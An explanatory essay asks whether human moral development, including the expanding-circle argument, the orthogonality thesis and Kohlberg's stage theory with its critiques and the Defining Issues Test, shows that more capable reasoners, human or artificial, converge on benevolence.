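# Does human moral development show that capable reasoners converge on benevolence?

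## The argument from better reasoning to benevolence

The convergence claim is that agents who reason well enough will come to share benevolent goals, whatever goals they began with. Older versions appear in Socrates, who argued that virtue is a form of knowledge and so nobody knowingly does wrong, and in Kant, who grounded moral agency in rationality. Today the claim often comes up in arguments about advanced artificial intelligence, because if it is true, a machine far more intelligent than any person would be benevolent without anyone having to work out how to make it so. Supporters usually point out that children become more considerate as they learn to think, and that educated societies have given up practices, such as slavery, that earlier societies took for granted.

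In everyday use, "wise" and "enlightened" cover several traits that a person can have separately. Reasoning capacity is how well an agent draws inferences, learns and solves problems; in humans, psychologists usually measure it with intelligence tests. Moral reasoning means the considerations a person gives or recognizes in deciding what is right, whether or not the person acts on them. Moral motivation is willingness to do what one judges right when it requires sacrifice. Benevolence means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake and acting on that care. A good confidence trickster, for example, reasons well and may fully understand an argument about fairness, but has no benevolence towards the victim.

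### The human case at its strongest

The philosopher Peter Singer's 1981 book gave this intuition its best-known image, an expanding circle of moral concern. According to WAMC's *Expanding the circle of moral concern* (2016), the circle starts with the family or tribe and widens to nations, all humans and perhaps animals, and increasingly sophisticated reasoning helps people see why it should. Someone who thinks only in concrete terms sees his own pain and a stranger's as two different things, but someone who thinks abstractly sees both as cases of pain and needs a reason to count one and ignore the other. The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the same idea to history. In the summary that Shine printed, abstract reasoning lets people detach themselves from a parochial perspective, which leads to better moral commitments, including the avoidance of violence.

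Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, took this further in Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?* IQ scores rose by about three points a decade from the early twentieth century on (the Flynn effect). Almost all the gains came on two subtests of abstract reasoning, one on identifying what two things have in common and the other on completing a pattern of figures. Shermer thinks the same skill lets people apply the Golden Rule, which requires them to imagine swapping places with someone else, and that the gains have led to what Pinker calls a "moral Flynn effect". Part of his evidence is a 2008 paper by Ian Deary and colleagues, which found that British children with higher IQs at ten were more likely to endorse anti-racist and socially liberal attitudes at thirty. However, the study measured only attitudes, and the researchers themselves classed those attitudes as enlightened.

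In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2023) uses this intuition to argue against those who fear intelligent machines. He argues that education has not only helped people reach their goals but also "improved their goals", and he credits it with the abolition of slavery and the emancipation of women. In his view, anyone who believes that knowledge makes people better cannot also believe that intelligence and goals are independent in practice. He treats the Second World War as a test of this, and says the more moral side won in part because it attracted the smarter and more thoughtful people. The war is a poor test because Szilard, Meitner and several others on his list of scientists were refugees from Nazi persecution, and would have had reason to oppose Hitler at any level of intelligence.

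### Four links

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Greater reasoning capacity improves moral reasoning.
2. Better moral reasoning leads people to agree on what is right, and what they agree on is benevolence.
3. People act on what they judge to be right.
4. What holds for humans in these respects holds for other minds.

The argument needs the first link because people might put extra reasoning capacity into chess or tax avoidance and leave their moral thinking unchanged. The second link combines two claims, that better reasoners converge and that they converge on benevolence, and it is easy to establish one and assume the other. Better reasoners might each become more consistent and still reach different conclusions, or they might agree on something other than benevolence. An essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) raises the latter possibility for superintelligent machines,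 which might reason their way to some higher purpose and conclude that humans do not matter.

Agreement can also have causes unrelated to reasoning. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether future people will aim at what is truly good, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. An observer who saw only the change in opinion might attribute it to moral insight. The essay's test is that convergence must be widespread, accurate, and motivating. People can widely agree on an accurate moral view without being motivated to act on it, as when many accept that they ought to give money to charity but don't give it.

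The third link concerns that failure. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024) describes the extreme case, an amoralist who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives sound moral advice but has no motivation to act on any of it. Philosophers disagree over whether such a person sincerely *judges* that an act is wrong or only uses the words, but the answer makes little difference to people the amoralist might harm.

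The fourth link uses human development as evidence about artificial minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different only because people are used to comparing humans with one another. Their brains are nearly identical, and both come from an evolutionary history that favored some concern for other members of the group. If humans become benevolent as they learn to reason, the reasoning may be producing the benevolence, or it may be drawing out a concern that was already there, which an artificial mind need not have.

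Researchers could skip the middle of the chain and measure whether more intelligent people behave better. A clear positive answer would be good news about humans whatever the explanation. But it would be hard to extend to machines, because the fourth link depends on *why* capable people behave better. If they understand moral arguments and act on them, a machine might do the same, but if they behave better because they have better jobs and more to lose, the finding has no obvious bearing on machines.

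### How strong a claim?

People who argue about convergence often have different claims in mind. The universal claim is that every sufficiently capable reasoner becomes benevolent. The default claim is that most do unless something interferes. The tendency claim is only that better reasoning makes benevolence somewhat more likely.

One capable, well-informed and callous person would refute the universal version of the claim, that every capable reasoner converges on benevolence. Establishing it would take an argument about the nature of reasoning itself, because no number of benevolent examples would be enough. In practice, a counterexample is hard to confirm, since a defender can always reply that the callous person did not reason well enough. The defender then needs to define "enough" without mentioning benevolence, or the claim is true by definition and predicts nothing.

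The default version is a claim about how often capable reasoners are benevolent and what it takes to break that pattern. It would be supported by high rates of benevolence among very capable reasoners who started from different upbringings and aims, and by signs that capable but callous agents need a special explanation. Aaronson holds roughly this view. He grants that a superintelligence *could* care for nothing but paperclips, but says that when intelligence and goals are so far apart, "there was normally some effort spent prying them apart." Human data can make the default version plausible for humans, but extending it to minds in general would require evidence from minds that do not share the human starting point.

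The tendency version requires only that capacity and benevolent conduct correlate positively in large samples, even after researchers adjust for factors such as income and schooling. It is the easiest version to support and the least useful. If capacity raises the odds of benevolence only a little, many highly capable agents will still care about nobody, and one with enough power could do great harm.

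The best-known denial of convergence is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so a machine could be superb at working out how to get paperclips and want nothing except paperclips.

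The words "in principle" limit Bostrom's thesis to which minds are possible, and he makes no estimate of which ones engineers are likely to build. His thesis therefore contradicts the universal version and leaves the default and tendency versions open. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the name hides this, since many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", which is a much stronger claim. Dung makes the related point that if superintelligence very probably, though not necessarily, came with good goals, the thesis would still be true, but the worry that people draw from it would mostly go away.

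### Correlations and effect sizes

Most of the human evidence is reported as one of three numbers. One is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relationship. Height and weight correlate at r = .44 among American adults (Funder and Ozer, 2019, *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*), which means that taller people tend to be heavier, with many exceptions.

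Squaring r gives the proportion of the variance (spread measured in squared units) in one quantity that goes with the other. Funder and Ozer warn against using this figure to judge importance, and they borrow an example to show why. Someone tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The dime's result correlates with the total winnings twice as strongly (r = .894) as the nickel's (r = .447), which matches the coins' values of ten and five cents. Squaring turns these correlations into 80 percent and 20 percent, which makes both look smaller and makes the dime seem to matter four times as much as the nickel.

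The standardized difference, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around their own group's average. Mind Hacks' *Sex differences in brain size* (2017) puts the average man's height 1.72 standard deviations above the average woman's (d = 1.72), though some women are still taller than some men. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of 1.72 corresponds to an r of about .65.

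Effects that large are rare in psychology. Funder and Ozer propose treating an r of .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large, and they suspect that a reported r of .40 or more is usually a gross overestimate.

These sizes matter for an argument with several links, because X can correlate positively with Y, and Y with Z, without X correlating positively with Z (Safer and Watson, 2008, *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*). If the two known correlations are a and b, the third can lie anywhere within √(1 − a²) × √(1 − b²) of their product, ab. When a and b are both .50, that range runs from −.50 to 1. The third correlation is certain to be positive only if a² + b² exceeds 1. Two equal correlations would each have to be above about .71, which is not a reasonable expectation in moral psychology.

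*When is correlation transitive?* shows that, if nothing else is known, the best guess for the correlation between the two ends of a chain is the product of the correlations at each link. Three links at .30 each would give an expected correlation of about .03 between reasoning capacity and benevolent action. Capacity might also improve conduct by some route that bypasses moral reasoning, which would make the true correlation higher, or it might make people better at excusing themselves, which would make it lower. Finding a solid correlation at each link therefore does not show that reasoning capacity and benevolent action are correlated.

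### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to infer benevolence directly from better reasoning. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine experiments with 3,895 mainly British participants to see whether people infer a machine's morality from its intelligence. They preregistered all nine, filing their plans before collecting the data.

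Four of the studies were pilots. In two of them, participants read optimistic or pessimistic forecasts of AI, or a description of a more intelligent or a less intelligent system. In the other two, they read about an existing AI that a breakthrough had made either much more intelligent or much more moral. In all four, greater intelligence led participants to expect greater morality.

The five main studies compared a fictional AI, OmegaAI, with a man named Tom. Some participants read that experts had rated the agent extremely high or very low in intelligence or in morality. Others read that a breakthrough had drastically raised one of those traits, with the breakthrough being in machine learning for OmegaAI and a pill for Tom. Participants expected a more intelligent agent to be more moral, whether it was the man or the machine. This effect was stronger for the machine when participants rated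 the same agent before and after the breakthrough. Participants also expected a more moral agent to be more intelligent.

In the last three studies, Myers and Everett asked separately about moral competence (knowing moral norms, foreseeing good and bad outcomes, explaining why an act was right or wrong) and moral motivation (wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair), because "moral" might have meant only "well informed about morality". They told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In the final study, participants directly rated how much a leap in intelligence would change each quality, on a scale from "drastically reduced" to "drastically increased". Here d is the average expected change divided by the spread of the answers, so it can't be compared directly with a difference between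 groups such as men and women.

| Expected effect of a leap in intelligence | OmegaAI (d) | Tom (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Moral motivation | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The second row is the striking one. Participants reasonably expected a smarter agent to understand moral norms better, but they also expected it to *care* more about them, although the only change they knew of was in its skill at getting what it wanted.

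These findings are not evidence about whether the expectation is correct, and the method has limits. Participants learned little about the agent from the short stories beyond its intelligence, and some questions began by reminding them of it, which encourages people to base their answers on it. They may also have assumed that the developers of an advanced AI would have made it ethical, though that cannot explain the results for Tom. A halo effect, in which one good quality makes people rate the others more highly, probably explains some of the pattern too. Myers and Everett reply that a simple halo effect would have raised every rating equally, which did not happen. They also cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people instead associated superhuman intelligence from brain implants and similar enhancements with immorality.

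Danger ratings were inconsistent. A more intelligent OmegaAI seemed slightly less dangerous in one study (d = −0.17), clearly more dangerous in the last, and no different in two others. Participants apparently noticed that a more capable machine could do more damage, even as they credited it with better intentions.

Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems now tend to match human moral intuitions better, but they attribute this largely to training that developers add for that purpose. Someone who infers good behavior from intelligence alone will therefore often be right about today's commercial systems, but could be badly wrong about an equally capable system without that training.

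## Stage theories of moral development and how well the stages hold up

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg gave the best-known defense of the argument's first link, from reasoning capacity to moral reasoning. Both held that children work out much of morality for themselves, somewhat as they work out how numbers behave, rather than just absorbing it from their parents. A child who learns to think better should therefore also come to think better about right and wrong. If Piaget and Kohlberg were right, moral growth would depend a good deal on reasoning itself, and a very different kind of mind might develop in the same way.

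### Piaget's two moralities

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), Piaget described two ways of thinking about rules. Young children believe that rules come from adults or God and that nobody may change them. *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (Crain, 1985) reports that from about age 10 or 11, children see rules as devices for getting along, which people may change if everyone agrees. Piaget also told children about a boy who broke 15 cups while trying to help his mother, and another who broke one cup while trying to steal cookies. Younger children thought the first boy had done worse because he had done more damage. Older children tended to judge by each boy's intentions.

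Part of this change is cognitive. To weigh a good intention against a bad result, a child has to keep both in mind at once, which *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014) lists as a mark of the later morality. The child also has to outgrow egocentrism, the failure to notice that other people see things differently.

The rest of the change is social, and Piaget thought it came mainly from dealing with other children. A parent can end a quarrel with an order, but two children of equal standing have to find an arrangement that both accept, and in doing so they learn to think of fairness as mutual. According to the educational site MoralEdK12, Piaget also thought that this later morality affects behavior more strongly, because children find a rule more compelling when they regard it as fair than when an adult has simply laid it down.

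### Kohlberg's stages and the Heinz dilemma

Kohlberg suspected that moral thinking keeps developing after the age of 12. For his 1958 dissertation at the University of Chicago, he interviewed boys of 10, 13 and 16 about moral dilemmas. In the most famous one, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist in her town has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half of that, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or let him pay the rest later. Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked the boys whether Heinz should have done it.

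The interviewer then asks why, along with further questions such as whether Heinz had a right to the drug and what sentence a judge should give him. Scorers classify the reasons and ignore the yes-or-no answer. Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages, two at each of three levels. The examples below follow Crain's account.

| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | A typical comment on Heinz |
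|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished for it |
| Preconventional | 2 | Serving one's own interests, often through fair deals | He may need his wife to look after the children, but prison may be too high a price |
| Conventional | 3 | Having good motives and living up to what others expect | No husband should sit back and watch his wife die |
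| Conventional | 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping society in order | He meant well, but if everyone stole for a good reason there would be chaos |
| Postconventional | 5 | Respecting the rights and procedures that any good society would have | Her life matters more than his property, and the judge should punish Heinz lightly |
| Postconventional | 6 | Following principles that everyone could accept from any position | The druggist would put life first if he might turn out to be the wife |

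At the preconventional level, people treat morality as something outside themselves, to obey or bargain with. At the conventional level, they reason as members of a family or society. At the postconventional level, they judge laws and customs by principles that could be justified to everyone affected.

A person's stage depends on the reasoning behind their answer. Most children at Stage 1 condemn the theft, but a child who defends it by saying that Heinz won't get into trouble, because he asked first and didn't take anything big, is also at Stage 1. A boy at Stage 2 thought Heinz could steal the drug if he wanted his wife to live, but didn't have to if he would rather marry someone younger and better-looking. People at different stages can also give the same answer. A small child and a middle-aged lawyer may both object that stealing is against the law, but the child can add only that thieves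 go to jail, while the lawyer can explain what would happen to a society without laws.

Under this way of scoring, two people can reach the same stage without converging on the same moral views. Crain gives the example of two cultures with opposite attitudes to fighting. At Stage 4, a person from one might argue that constant fighting would bring anarchy, and a person from the other that society would break down if nobody defended their honor. Both now reason in a more sophisticated way, but they still disagree as much as before. Kohlberg expected people to agree eventually, but only at the top of the stage sequence.

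### How reasoning drives the change

Kohlberg thought people move up a stage when they meet an objection that their present way of thinking can't handle. Suppose a man says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it, and a friend points out that Nazi Germany was a well-organized society. He can't answer her with Stage 4 reasoning, and if the problem bothers him enough, he may start asking what makes a society good, which is the question of Stage 5. Kohlberg denied both that the stages unfold according to a genetic plan and that adults teach them.

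Kohlberg's student Moshe Blatt tested in classrooms whether argument could move students to higher stages. He led 12 weekly discussions in which sixth graders argued over dilemmas, and he encouraged arguments one stage above the level of most of the class. More than half the students moved up a full stage. Later attempts by Blatt and others usually produced gains of a third of a stage or less, though still more than in control groups, so argument seems to move people up the stages, but slowly.

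Kohlberg also tried to specify what improves from one stage to the next. Piaget had explained logical development by mental operations that children learn to reverse. For example, a child who sees water poured into a taller glass understands that the amount is unchanged once she can imagine pouring it back. According to *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999), Kohlberg proposed similar "justice operations". A moral judgment is reversible to the extent that the person making it could still accept it after changing places with the others involved.

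Reversibility grows from stage to stage. A child at Stage 1 knows only the authorities' point of view. At Stage 2, two parties with their own interests trade favors. Someone at Stage 3 can look at a relationship from the outside and ask how he would want to be treated in the other person's place. Stage 4 extends this to strangers, since everyone obeys the same law and expects the same of others. But Rest and colleagues call this only partial reciprocity, because a law that everyone obeys may still treat some people badly.

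Stage 6 completes the process with what Kohlberg called "ideal reversibility" or "moral musical chairs". Each person imagines being in everyone's position in turn and gives up any claim he could not defend from all of them. Kohlberg took the idea from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked readers to imagine choosing the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in it. If the druggist did not know whether he would turn out to be himself or Heinz's dying wife, he would not risk a rule that puts property before life. Everyone who goes through the exercise therefore reaches the same verdict, that she must be saved.

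This exercise is a small example of the convergence claim, and Crain points out that it works only if everyone involved receives full and equal respect. The druggist needs imagination and logic to see the situation from the wife's perspective, but he also has to give her interests as much weight as his own profits. The exercise doesn't explain why a selfish druggist would agree to that.

### Necessary but not sufficient

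Kohlberg held that each moral stage requires a certain level of logical thinking and perspective-taking, but that a person can have both and still not reach the stage. This is a more modest claim about reasoning capacity than his reputation suggests. For example, a person must be able to think about something as abstract as a social order to reason about how theft affects it, but many people who can think that abstractly may never apply the ability to theft.

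If the claim is right, hardly anyone with weak logic should reach a high moral stage. Crain concludes that there should also be many people who are logical, and even socially perceptive, but whose moral judgment remains undeveloped. The evidence available to Crain fitted this pattern. For instance, children seemed to reach Stage 2 only after making equivalent progress in logical and social thinking.

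Kohlberg's theory, the most famous one connecting reasoning with moral growth, fits poorly with the universal version of the convergence claim. In his account, reasoning ability makes the higher stages possible, but reaching them also requires experience with other people, especially open disagreement with people who can't be overruled. A mind that had never needed to settle anything with an equal would lack that experience, however clever it was.

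### Why higher was supposed to be better

Kohlberg meant his sequence as moral philosophy as well as psychology. He thought later stages come later because they are better, since each keeps the insights of the one before and solves a problem that the earlier stage could not. A person at Stage 4 still understands that Heinz had good motives but also sees what would happen if everybody with good motives stole. A person at Stage 5 still values order but knows that an orderly society can be cruel.

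Kohlberg's followers could cite experiments by James Rest, who later led the University of Minnesota group that revised the theory, in support of Kohlberg's theory. Rest presented adolescents with arguments from different stages. They understood arguments from below their own stage but disliked them, and they preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Crain suggests that they may have sensed that it was more adequate. Another possibility is that they were impressed by how it sounded.

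A deeper problem is that how "adequate" a stage is depends on what the reasoner wants. Stage 5 thinking is better than Stage 2 thinking at settling conflicts when everyone involved matters. But Stage 2 thinking may work perfectly well for someone who only wants a good deal, and it is hard to find a logical error in it. Kohlberg could reply that a claim isn't a moral claim if the person making it would reject it in the other party's position. A clever egoist can accept that and stop making sincere moral claims.

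### Do people climb the stages in order?

Kohlberg's early evidence came from comparing boys of different ages. The older boys gave higher-stage answers, but that can't show that any one boy went through the stages in order. The first two studies to follow the same teenagers retested them every three years. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but, contrary to the theory, some appeared to have skipped a stage and others had moved back to an earlier one.

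Kohlberg blamed his scoring system, which he thought gave too much weight to what people said and too little to the structure of their reasoning. He and his colleagues used interviews with seven boys from the original sample to write a stricter manual. In 1983, Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman published the main test, which covered 51 other boys from the sample. The researchers had interviewed them every three or four years over 20 years, each at least three times. According to Crain, none of these boys skipped a stage, and only about 6 percent showed signs of going backwards. Four other longitudinal studies gave similar results, although two of them found regression in up to 15 percent of cases.

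Rewriting a measure after it gives unwelcome results is a risky way to test a theory. Scoring boys whose interviews had not shaped the new manual reduces that risk. The absence of skipped stages is also stronger evidence than it looks, because a boy who entered and left a stage between two interviews would have seemed to skip it. But the researchers who revised the manual knew what sequence they hoped to find, and they had made the higher stages harder to reach, which may have caused some apparent skips to be scored as single steps.

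The evidence that stages are unified ways of thinking is weaker. Across nine dilemmas, people gave answers at their main stage about two-thirds of the time and at other stages the rest of the time. Crain considers this a fair degree of consistency, given that some people would have been between stages. Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph of the 1983 data, shows the stages overlapping in the group as a whole. Stages 1 and 2 decline sharply in early adolescence, Stage 3 rises and then falls, and Stage 4 climbs steadily into young adulthood.

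### The stages in other cultures

If the sequence came from reasoning and not from American schooling, it should appear everywhere. John Snarey's 1985 review examined 45 studies from 27 countries. Looking back on that work, Snarey and Samuelson report that researchers have found the first four stages in virtually all cultural groups, and some postconventional reasoning in every complex society with a developed education system, including India, Japan and Taiwan. Boyes and Walker (1988), in *Implications of Cultural Diversity for the Universality Claims of Kohlberg's Theory*, concluded that the criteria for a strict stage model hold universally. In 2007 Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 further studies from 23 countries and again found that the lower stages were widespread. These studies used a shorter questionnaire that covers only Stages 1 to 4, so they can't show whether postconventional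 reasoning is also widespread.

But people in different places stop at different stages. Most middle-class adults in American cities reach Stage 4, and cities elsewhere look similar, but in isolated villages researchers rarely found adults beyond Stage 3. Kohlberg thought this was because Stage 3 works very well where everybody knows everybody. When people move to a city, he argued, they find that care and good intentions don't govern dealings between strangers, and they start to see the point of formal law.

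That explanation is sensible, but it means the endpoint of moral development depends on the problems people face in their society. Villagers who never reach Stage 4 may reason just as well as city dwellers but have had no use for Stage 4 reasoning.

In the cognitive-developmental account given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development*, children learn by trial and error in their dealings with others. On this account, the lower stages look so similar across cultures partly because human motivation and the basic institutions of social life are similar everywhere. The sequence could therefore be universal among humans and still depend on motives that other minds might lack.

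### Can people see the order for themselves?

A theory that says each stage improves on the last also implies that people who reach a stage should recognize it as better than the earlier ones. Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, tested this by asking 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students to sort statements from simplistic to wise. The statements came from Kohlberg's scoring manual and were divided into three sets of nine, with one statement for each stage from 1 to 5 and one for each step in between. One set gave reasons for Heinz not to steal the drug, another gave reasons for him to steal it, and the third came from a dilemma about a promise. The statements within each set all supported the same choice and were roughly the same length, and participants were told to ignore whether they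 agreed with that choice.

Boom and colleagues then correlated each person's order with Kohlberg's. The average correlation was .59 and .53 in the two groups of university students, .42 among the 16-year-olds and .34 among the 14-year-olds. These correlations are high for psychology, but individuals varied a great deal. Only two of the 749 participants gave the same ranking in all three sets.

To see whether participants shared some other order, the researchers calculated the order and spacing of the nine statements that best fit everyone's rankings. No alternative did better overall than Kohlberg's. The university groups clearly separated the statements up to Stage 4 and the high school groups up to Stage 3, but the students couldn't reliably tell the stages above those apart. Participants who scored higher on a separate test of moral judgment also came closer to Kohlberg's order, with average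 correlations of .33 in the lowest group, .48 in the middle and .62 in the highest.

This supports the idea that people can see what was wrong with a way of thinking they have outgrown. It is less clear that they see it as *morally* worse, because the researchers asked about good sense and wisdom and avoided the word "moral", which has old-fashioned associations for Dutch students. They also could not completely rule out that the difference between Stages 4 and 5 reflects political outlook.

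In *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, Hofmann, Miller and Epstein repeated a 1978 study that had found the expected order in people's ratings of items from the Defining Issues Test, which Rest's group developed. They tested 234 participants in three age groups, with a more representative group of adults than the original study, and found no clear evidence of any specific order.

### The missing top of the staircase

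Stage 5 appears in Kohlberg's data only when the men are in their mid-twenties, and it never becomes common. Kohlberg and other researchers failed to find people who reasoned consistently at Stage 6, and he came to think that his dilemmas could not distinguish it from Stage 5. While preparing the new scoring manual, he dropped Stage 6, called it a "theoretical stage", and had scorers count all postconventional answers as Stage 5. Its best-known examples, the moral leaders Gandhi and Martin Luther King, were not research subjects.

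Rest and colleagues regard the shortage of people at the highest stages as especially serious because Kohlberg used those stages to define the whole sequence. Stage 3 counts as progress over Stage 2 because it is closer to impartial justice. If almost nobody reaches the highest stages, the claim that people develop toward impartial justice rests on Kohlberg's philosophy rather than his interviews.

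The gap in the evidence also affects the stages that matter most to the convergence claim, Stages 5 and 6, where principled concern for everyone enters. The evidence is good for Stages 1 to 4, which take a person from fear of punishment to respect for the social order. But someone can respect the social order and still be cruel to people it excludes. Rest and colleagues give the Alabama governor George Wallace's law-and-order politics as an example of how conventional thinking can become harmful.

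### Four objections

The psychologist Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in 1982 that he had built a theory of human development on interviews with boys. She argued that women more often approach moral problems through care and responsibility for particular people, and that a scheme that ranks justice highest wrongly places this reasoning at Stage 3. Later data do not support the suspicion that the tests score women unfairly low. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) report in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research* that sex explains less than half a percent of the variance in scores on the Defining Issues Test.

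Gilligan's other point, that the theory leaves out much of morality, is harder to answer, and the theory's defenders largely concede it. In his later writings, Kohlberg acknowledged that its scope was limited. Rest's group says that the theory deals best with "macromorality", the laws and institutions by which strangers cooperate, and covers little of "micromorality", which includes kindness, loyalty and helping the people one meets. This is a large concession for the question of whether reasoning leads to benevolence, because much of benevolence is micromorality.

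Elliot Turiel, a former student of Kohlberg's, challenged his account of the early stages. In Kohlberg's theory, young children do not distinguish morality from convention, and people separate the two fully only when they reach postconventional reasoning. Turiel asked children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it, or if the teacher allowed it. Preschool children typically say that hitting someone would still be wrong, but they are much more accepting of breaking a rule about what to wear or how to address a teacher if the teacher permits it.

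Rest and colleagues reply that conventional and postconventional thinking do form a sequence, at least in adolescents and adults. Both sides may be right about different problems. A four-year-old can know that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says, and still have no idea what to do when obeying a law that protects one person's property would let another person die. If both sides are right, reasoning helps people handle hard cases, but they already object to hurting others before they can reason well. This would favor the possibility that development draws out a concern that humans start with.

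The anthropologist Richard Shweder questioned whether Kohlberg's highest stages are the highest for everyone. In a study in Bhubaneswar, India, published in 1987, he and his colleagues found that many devout Hindus considered acts such as a widow eating fish seriously wrong, and wrong everywhere, though an American would see at most a breach of local custom. Shweder later distinguished three kinds of ethics, centered on individual autonomy, community and divinity. In his view, Kohlberg had treated the first, which dominates among educated Westerners, as the endpoint of everyone's moral development. He also argued that the reasons people give in interviews reflect what their culture has taught them rather than a developing logic of justice.

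Boom and colleagues answer that cultural learning does not easily explain why older and morally more advanced students in their study recognized more of the sequence. Other critics of Shweder deny that cultures are so uniform. The handbook chapter *Moral Development in Culture* draws on research in which people in Western and non-Western societies alike value both personal autonomy and dependence on one another. Jensen and McKenzie try to combine the two traditions by tracing each of Shweder's ethics across the lifespan. They argue that reasons based on autonomy appear early in childhood and stay about equally common into adulthood, though the specific reasons change.

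These replies defend the lower stages better than the higher ones. Even Snarey and Samuelson, who are sympathetic to Kohlberg, accept that postconventional reasoning is more varied outside the West and that researchers have found genuine ethical principles there that his manual does not cover. Reasoning may lead people in every culture to question custom without leading them all to the same principles.

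In 2005 Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton proposed giving up Kohlberg's approach. Heinz's problem is hypothetical, and nobody who discusses it has anything to lose. In everyday life, they argued, people use moral judgments for practical purposes such as keeping up cooperation, making a good impression and excusing themselves, and the same person reasons at different stages depending on the situation. Gibbs (2006), in *Should Kohlberg's Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality Be Replaced*, called this proposal premature at best. He agreed that Kohlberg's own model was inadequate, as many of Kohlberg's followers do, but thought that critics should first consider the improved versions. He also argued that Krebs and Denton had underestimated how far moral stage is related to behavior, including sudden action in emergencies. His case for continuing the research program is reasonable, but he gives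 up the original idea of a stage as a single structure that governs all of a person's moral thinking at a given age.

### From stages to schemas

By the end of the century, the theory had also lost support because developmental psychologists had largely moved on from Piaget's account of how intelligence grows. Lapsley and Narvaez observe that the theory had always drawn authority from Piaget.

Rest's group kept what they thought the evidence supported and replaced the staircase model. In their version, people have several ways of thinking about moral questions available at once, and they develop by using the more advanced ones more often. The group borrows the psychologist Robert Siegler's image of overlapping waves, each rising as the one before it recedes. The ways of thinking are schemas, which are general knowledge structures in long-term memory that people use to interpret new situations.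 For example, a person who has been to many restaurants has a schema for what happens in one, and uses it to fill in details that a story about a restaurant leaves out.

There are three moral schemas. The *personal interest* schema combines Kohlberg's Stages 2 and 3. People who use it consider what each person in a situation, including those they love, stands to gain or lose. The *maintaining norms* schema corresponds to Stage 4. People who rely on it have discovered that society is a system, and they want clear rules that apply to everyone because they think the alternative is anarchy. The *postconventional* schema replaces Stages 5 and 6. It bases obligations on ideals that people can share, that apply to everyone reciprocally, and that are open to debate and tests of consistency.

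This last definition is deliberately much looser than Kohlberg's and no longer requires agreement with Rawls. The libertarian Robert Nozick and communitarian critics of liberalism qualify. Nietzsche does not, because he saw cooperation as a ploy of the weak, and neither do religious views that place God's will beyond scrutiny. Rest and colleagues still hold that the postconventional schema is ethically better, not merely later in development. But someone can now reach the highest level by defending any moral views through shareable ideals and open argument. Rawls and Nozick both do so, yet they disagree about whether the state should tax the rich to help the poor.

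### The Defining Issues Test

Most of the evidence for the schemas comes from the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which Rest began developing in the 1970s as a quicker alternative to Kohlberg's interviews. Participants read a dilemma, decide what the character should do, and then see a list of considerations, mostly phrased as questions. For the Heinz dilemma, these include whether a community's laws are going to be upheld and whether it isn't natural for a loving husband to care so much that he would steal. Participants rate each item's importance and rank the four most important. The list also includes some meaningless but lofty-sounding items to identify people who choose whatever seems most profound.

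The items are brief on purpose. If the theory is right, a fragment of an argument is enough to activate a schema the reader already has, and the item then seems important. The same words seem pointless or obscure to someone without the schema.

The traditional score, called P, is the percentage of points that go to postconventional items. The item ranked first gets four points, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. The original test has six dilemmas, for a total of 60 points. Someone who ranked postconventional items first and third in every dilemma would get 36 points, for a P score of 60. A newer score, N2, also takes into account how firmly a person rejects the lower-stage items.

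Postconventional thinking turns up far more often on the DIT than in interviews. Rest and colleagues' explanation is that people can recognize reasoning they couldn't produce themselves. Most people couldn't recite their telephone number from ten years ago, but many could pick it out of a list of five. Kohlberg credited people only with reasoning they could put into words, but experiments in other areas of psychology have shown that people often can't describe the thinking behind their judgments. Interviews also seem to reflect the interviewer. Rest and colleagues remark that Kohlberg's subjects sounded like Rawls, while Gilligan's sounded like feminists.

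Kohlberg never quite trusted the test, calling it "quick and dirty" and comparing it to alchemy. Its reliability is adequate, since the scores of people who take it twice correlate at around .80. Postconventional scores also correlate at over .60 with measures of how well people understand moral arguments. Rest's group found that people who rely mainly on one schema, whichever it is, make decisions more easily and consistently than people who mix all three, which is some evidence that the schemas are real.

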